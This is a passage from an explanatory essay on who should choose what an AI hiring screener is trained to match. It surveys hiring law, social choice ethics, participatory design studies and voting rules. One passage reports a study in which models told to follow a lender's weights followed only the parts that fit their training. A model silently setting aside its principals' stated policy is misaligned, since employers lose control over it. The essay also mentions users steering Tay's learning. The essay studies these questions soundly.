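| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the same impact ratio as under the four-fifths rule, by race and sex, but doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without violating it, though the published figure might help an applicant sue under another law. Penalties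 can reach $1,500 per violation for each day, but the state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak.

California regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, applies to automated systems. They also require employers to keep the related data for four years. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, and its response to the results can count as evidence for or against the employer. Separate privacy rules require many businesses to notify applicants about such systems from January 2027.

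Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The ZIP code ban comes closer than most American law to regulating what a screener may learn from, but it covers only one of the many proxies on a résumé.

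Colorado's 2024 act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers also had to assess the system's effects and give rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to appeal. The act did not mention what a screen should be trained to predict, but it would have affected that choice, because an employer that knowingly matched its screen to biased past decisions would struggle to show reasonable care. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and debate about a narrower law continued.

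The EU AI Act addresses the record of past decisions most directly. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A provider that tunes a screener to past decisions therefore can't assume those decisions were unbiased, though the Act doesn't say whether to replace them with a debiased or an idealized target. If the screener keeps learning during use, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become training data. Employers must arrange human oversight and tell applicants that the system is in use.

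The Act also allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to find and correct bias. As adopted, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for recruitment software. Because the dates in both Colorado and the EU have been open to change, an employer needs to check the current text before relying on either.

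## Who has the standing to choose the target?

The law rules out some targets but leaves an employer several to choose from, and the choice is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital tunes its screener to match 5,000 decisions that its twelve recruiters made between 2022 and 2025. By using those recruiters as the reference population, the hospital has decided that their judgments count, though applicants had no part in making them. A recruiter who handled 1,500 of the applications made 30% of the decisions the screener will copy.

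Standing here means a legitimate claim to take part in choosing the target. Applicants could reasonably leave it to recruiters to judge individual applications, but they might still want a say in which recruiters the screener copies and whether it copies their prejudices too.

### Whose views, and how to count them

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by building an AI system that follows society's views, because society has no single view to follow. Designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement) and how to combine their answers (aggregation), and each decision can change the result.

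How we measure people's views matters because people often don't act as they think they should. In Baum's example, a self-driving car that learned from an environmentalist's fast driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save fuel. A recruiter may likewise believe in treating groups A and B equally and still advance 60% of one and 45% of the other. The actual, debiased and idealized targets are different measures of recruiters' views. All three can give standing to recruiters alone, so an employer can debate which to use without consulting anyone else.

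Seth Baum argues that designers can't use a vote to decide who has standing, because somebody first has to decide who votes. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) similarly argues that adding up people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight.

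Seth Baum argues that calling a crowd wise requires a standard of better results, and that taking this standard from the crowd itself would be circular. He is replying to people who defend following many views on the ground that crowds are wise. Employers have a standard outside the crowd for some hiring questions. They can test recruiters' pooled forecasts against later job performance, but they can't use performance data to determine how much unfairness is acceptable in exchange for saving money.

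People who know how a system learns can also influence what it learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned how to talk from the people who wrote to it most, and a persistent minority taught it vulgarities. A manager who knew that this year's decisions would train the next screener could reject everyone with a career break, and the screener might go on rejecting such applicants for years. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, proposes ethical standards for telling good influence from bad, and governance to act on them.

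### Employers and recruiters

An employer pays the wages, bears the cost of a bad hire, is legally liable for discrimination and knows what the organisation is trying to achieve. These are good reasons to let it decide what a job requires, but they don't entitle it to decide how much unequal treatment applicants must accept.

Several organisations with different interests may share the employer's role. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a recruitment agency whose software recommends CVs to its recruiters. Client companies are affected by the recruiters' choices but never see the recommendations. The researchers interviewed 40 people about fairness, drawn from the agency, its recruiters, its clients and job seekers, and the agency may not share the values of the other three groups. If such an agency matched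 its software to its own recruiters' decisions, its clients would have as little say in the target as the applicants.

Recruiters can claim expertise from reading thousands of applications, although Lerner and Bergman's results cast doubt on how well that experience helps them pick good candidates. Even a recruiter who is good at this has no special authority on whether a career break for childcare should count against someone. Recruiters also have a personal stake, because an AI screener that copies them closely may replace them.

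### Applicants

Applicants usually have the most at stake. A hospital that rejects a good coordinator can interview someone else, while the coordinator may lose months of income. Baum links the American slogan "no taxation without representation" to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

Applying for a job isn't much evidence of consent to the employer's hiring method. About two thirds of Americans wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, according to a 2023 Pew survey cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). Many of them will have to apply to such employers anyway.

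Applicants might vote for whatever rule advances them. This is less of a problem if they choose a general rule before they know how it would treat them, as a panel of last year's applicants could. Deciding who counts as an applicant is harder, and political theorists call this the boundary problem. A target chosen today affects people who haven't applied yet, and it can change who applies. In Brazil, more women applied after public-sector hiring became more impartial. Last year's applicants are easy to reach, but they are the people the old process attracted.

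Baum discusses proxies for people who can't take part, as when an absent member lets a trusted colleague vote on their behalf. A trade union or job seekers' organisation could act as a proxy for future applicants. But somebody would have to choose the proxy, and an employer would be tempted to choose an agreeable one.

### Developers

Developers influence hiring whether they want to or not, because post-training changes how models respond to race, sex and disability before any employer writes a prompt. Using this influence deliberately may be better, especially where an employer would otherwise copy past discrimination. But neither employers nor applicants appointed developers to do this, and a developer's mistake affects all its clients at once.

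Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured how closely models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. They estimated how much weight an organisation gave to each feature of a case in its past decisions, did the same for the model, and compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \beta_{\text{org}} \rVert \, \lVert \beta_{\text{model}} \rVert}$$

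Here $\beta_{\text{org}}$ and $\beta_{\text{model}}$ are the employer's and the model's lists of weights. A similarity of 1 means the relative weights are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. If an employer weights experience three times as heavily as education and the model does the reverse, the similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10, or 0.6.

In the first study, ten models judged 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial. Their similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither price nor general ability predicted it. GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to code the features of the cases. When they told the models how heavily the court weighted each feature, similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but changed little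 for models that already resembled the court.

The second study used 1,000 German consumer-credit cases, whose good and bad ratings Weller and Barkett treat as the lender's past decisions. Those ratings depended partly on the applicant's sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. Five models started with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. When told the lender's weights, they relied more on legitimate features, such as the state of the applicant's bank account and the length of the loan. But four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status, and their use of sex and marital status hardly changed.

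A model instructed to follow an employer's policy may therefore follow only the parts that fit its training. That would protect applicants from a discriminatory policy, but it could also frustrate an employer whose policy is unusual but legitimate. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt the policy. The models were right in only 44 to 54% of the credit cases, compared with 71.5% for a simple formula fitted to the ratings, so the task may have been too hard for them. Weller and Barkett also ask whether a model should follow an organisation's past practice, its stated commitments or current regulation. Their method can reveal a conflict between these but can't determine which should take priority.

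### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature can act for people whom no employer would think to consult, including future applicants. Its rules bind every firm, so a careful employer doesn't have to worry that a careless competitor will save money by ignoring them. Voters can also remove legislators who choose badly.

However, legislators don't know the details of each job, so they can't judge whether a hospital ward's staff need patience more than clinical experience. Public policy can also change abruptly, as federal policy on disparate impact has. And a policy can have public support and still be unjust. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that technology may need built-in limits against oppressive practices, even those a society widely supports.

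### Can a principle pick the chooser?

Gabriel's own proposal starts from the fact that people disagree about morality. Even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. The same objection applies to building in the values of recruiters or developers. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair.

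Some principles may already have that support. An employer might want equal chances for equally qualified people because it finds better staff that way, and an applicant might want them as a matter of dignity. But Gabriel warns that people who agree on "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only the process or also who gains and loses. They might then disagree about how to treat Anna and Beth, whose scores differed partly because of earlier discrimination.

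Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Suppose you are equally likely to belong to A or B. If the screener copies the recruiters, your chance of an interview is 52.5%, the average of 60% and 45%. If it advances both groups at 52.5%, your chance is the same, so you would be indifferent if you cared only about the average. People behind the veil would choose equal treatment if they also cared how badly they could fare, as Rawls thought they would, or objected to unequal treatment in itself.

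T. M. Scanlon's contractualist test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The test compares individual objections one at a time instead of adding them up. An applicant from B has a strong objection to a screener that copies discrimination against B, while an applicant from A who loses an unearned advantage has a weak one, so copying known discrimination fails the test. Choosing between the debiased and idealized targets is harder because somebody has a serious objection to each. The debiased target uses a rough statistical correction that will misjudge some applicants, and the idealized target takes 200 hours of recruiters' time, which a small employer may find too expensive.

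Neither thought experiment needs a particular person to carry it out. They limit what anyone may choose, and they count most strongly against the actual target where the record is known to be biased. The principle that everyone affected should have a say comes closer to identifying who should choose, but it doesn't specify how much each person's say should count or who qualifies as affected. A hospital's choice of coordinator also affects patients, colleagues and the applicant's children. If each had one vote, the patients would easily outvote the applicants. Weighting votes by what each person has at stake seems fairer, but somebody would have to measure the stakes.

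### Letting people build the rule

The fullest attempt to share such a choice is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that distribute it. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend a recipient for each donation. The main trade-off was between giving to those in greatest need and keeping the drives short.

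The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers trained a separate model on each participant's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who chose between the two, ten preferred the trained model and five preferred their own rule. The participants' models then voted on each donation using the Borda rule. With $m$ options, each voter gives $m-1$ points to the first choice, $m-2$ to the second and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins.

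All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each had about eight times as many votes as a donor.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, fell from 68 under the charity's human dispatchers to 42. The typical recipient organisation was in a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more equally, with an index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may come from ending the dispatchers' habit of using familiar recipients. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values made a difference. The researchers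 didn't compare the result with an algorithm designed without participants.

Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. Staff also learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about driving time. Recruiters could likewise be wrong about what applicants want.

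The people who ate the food had no vote. The researchers explain that these people knew little about how the charity worked and that it had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. One participant called the algorithm the product of "everybody's brain power who were deemed to be important in this decision". An employer has its applicants' email addresses, so it would have less justification for leaving them out.

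*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a model's deployer choose whose judgments it follows. The system learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new case. The deployer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system estimates the jury's verdict by repeatedly drawing labellers who match it.

In their test, 18 moderators of online communities each designed a twelve-seat jury to decide which comments were toxic. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found among the original labellers, who were 74% white. These juries changed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about. Some of those changes may be due to the method itself, which was more accurate than the ordinary classifier even with the original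 mix of labellers.

A hospital could use this method to give ward managers more seats on the jury than the personnel department, but it couldn't seat applicants, because none of them labelled the data. Choosing jurors by sex or race also assumes that these traits predict the views the user wants represented, and a user can fill the jury with prejudiced people, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge.

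AI companies have consulted the public on a larger scale. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025) and compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out their intended behaviour. Most answers agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Anthropic trained a model on written principles drawn from public input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as the company's own version or better, and argues that the public can debate written principles more easily than thousands of individual ratings. That is a reason for an employer to write down its criteria before asking anyone about them.

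In these exercises the company kept control of the model. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews eight participatory projects, warns that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes asking who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them and how their input affects the result. An employer that asked applicants only about the wording of its rejection emails would do badly on all three questions.

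### One hospital, three rankings

Suppose a hospital, a panel representing its applicants and a regulator have to agree on a target. The hospital prefers the actual target because it is cheap, and likes the debiased target least because it fears lawsuits over adjustments by group. The applicants most want their applications read carefully. The regulator favours the debiased target because it can check the calculation, and because it suspects the hospital would choose the conditions for an idealized target to suit itself.

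| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Actual | Idealized | Debiased | Actual or idealized |
| Applicants | Idealized | Debiased | Actual | Idealized or debiased |
| Regulator | Debiased | Idealized | Actual | Debiased only |

The idealized target wins a majority vote against each of the other two. The applicants and the regulator prefer it to the actual target, and the hospital and the applicants prefer it to the debiased one. It also wins under the Borda rule, with four points against three for the debiased target and two for the actual one. If the hospital had 60% of the votes, the applicants 15% and the regulator 25%, the actual target would win the Borda count with 120 points to the idealized target's 115.

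If each party has a veto, no target is approved, which helps whoever is content to go without an agreement. The applicants and the regulator block the actual target, the regulator also blocks the idealized one, and the hospital blocks the debiased one. Without a screener, the hospital's recruiters carry on as before, so applicants get much the same decisions as they would have under the target they vetoed.

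Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a weaker veto that depends on a group's size. A group of $s$ voters out of $n$ can block an option if all of them disapprove of it and the share of options that they all rank above it is more than

$$1 - \frac{s}{n}$$

To block a target, one party out of three would have to prefer more than two thirds of the options to it, which is impossible with only three options. Two parties acting together must both prefer more than one third of the options, which here means both of the other targets. The applicants and the regulator both disapprove of the actual target and rank the debiased and idealized targets above it, so together they can block it. Nobody can block either of those two, so the parties still have to choose between them.

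Under divided authority, the regulator decides which targets are fair and checkable enough to use, the hospital chooses among those and defines what the job requires, and the applicants' panel sets the rules for notice and appeals. The regulator permits only the debiased target, so the hospital has to use it, although it likes that target least. If the hospital fixed the conditions for its recruiters' new decisions in advance and let an outsider check the votes, the regulator might also permit the idealized target. The hospital would then choose that target, which is the applicants' first choice.

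Dividing authority fits the parties' claims best, because knowing what a job requires, bearing the consequences and representing the public justify control over different decisions. The parties could still dispute who decides what. If the hospital could present the correction for bias as a question of what the job requires, it could keep control of the actual target.

A small change in one party's ranking can also leave the majority vote with no overall winner. Suppose the regulator ranked the actual target above the idealized one, because it could at least measure the bias in a record. The actual target would then beat the idealized one, which would beat the debiased one, which would beat the actual one. Baum describes this kind of cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet documented in 1785. If the parties voted on two targets first and put the winner against the third, the third would always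 win, so whoever set the order of the votes would choose the target.

Treating applicants as one party is also a choice. Suppose applicants from group A had their own vote and ranked the targets as the hospital does, because the actual target favours them. In the original example, the idealized target would then tie with the actual target instead of beating it two to one.

### What is owed to people who had no say

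Most applicants will have had no part in choosing the target, however the employer makes the choice. They can't object to a target they don't know about, so the employer should at least publish it. A useful notice would state whose decisions the screener was trained to match and from which years, what the employer corrected and how, whether the screener follows the majority or draws at random, and the advance rate for each group. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for publishing the Spec, that outsiders can use it to understand and criticise the company's approach.

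Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare this to a Batson challenge, an objection in an American court that the other side has removed jurors for a forbidden reason such as race. An applicant could ask why a hospital had trained its screener on the decisions of one department, or had left out the years when a different manager was in charge. Employers who fear that applicants will tailor their applications to a published target have a reason to withhold the exact weight of each phrase, but knowing which recruiters the screener copies gives applicants little to exploit.

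The employer also owes applicants a justification for the choice. Saying "Our recruiters have always done it this way" describes the target without justifying it. A hospital that chose this target could explain that it had tested its recruiters with matched applications and found no gap. Applicants could then ask to see the test.

Appeals are of limited use if they concern only the individual decision. Suppose an applicant from B appeals and a recruiter reviews the case by the standards in the record. The recruiter may find a misread date but will probably repeat the bias. Applicants therefore also need a way to challenge the target, and someone who didn't choose it should review the challenge.

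In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems. The systems differed in who decides, how often they err, and whether they offer an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit. If people value appeals only for correcting errors, appeals should matter less to them as the system makes fewer errors. If they also want to be heard, an employer would owe them a hearing even if its screener were very accurate. An employer could ask its own applicants similar questions before choosing a target.

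The target should also have an expiry date. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, that we may be making similar mistakes, and that tying AI too closely to present morality would be unwise. A screener matched to decisions from 2022 to 2025 will still apply the standards of those years in 2035 unless someone is responsible for reviewing the target.
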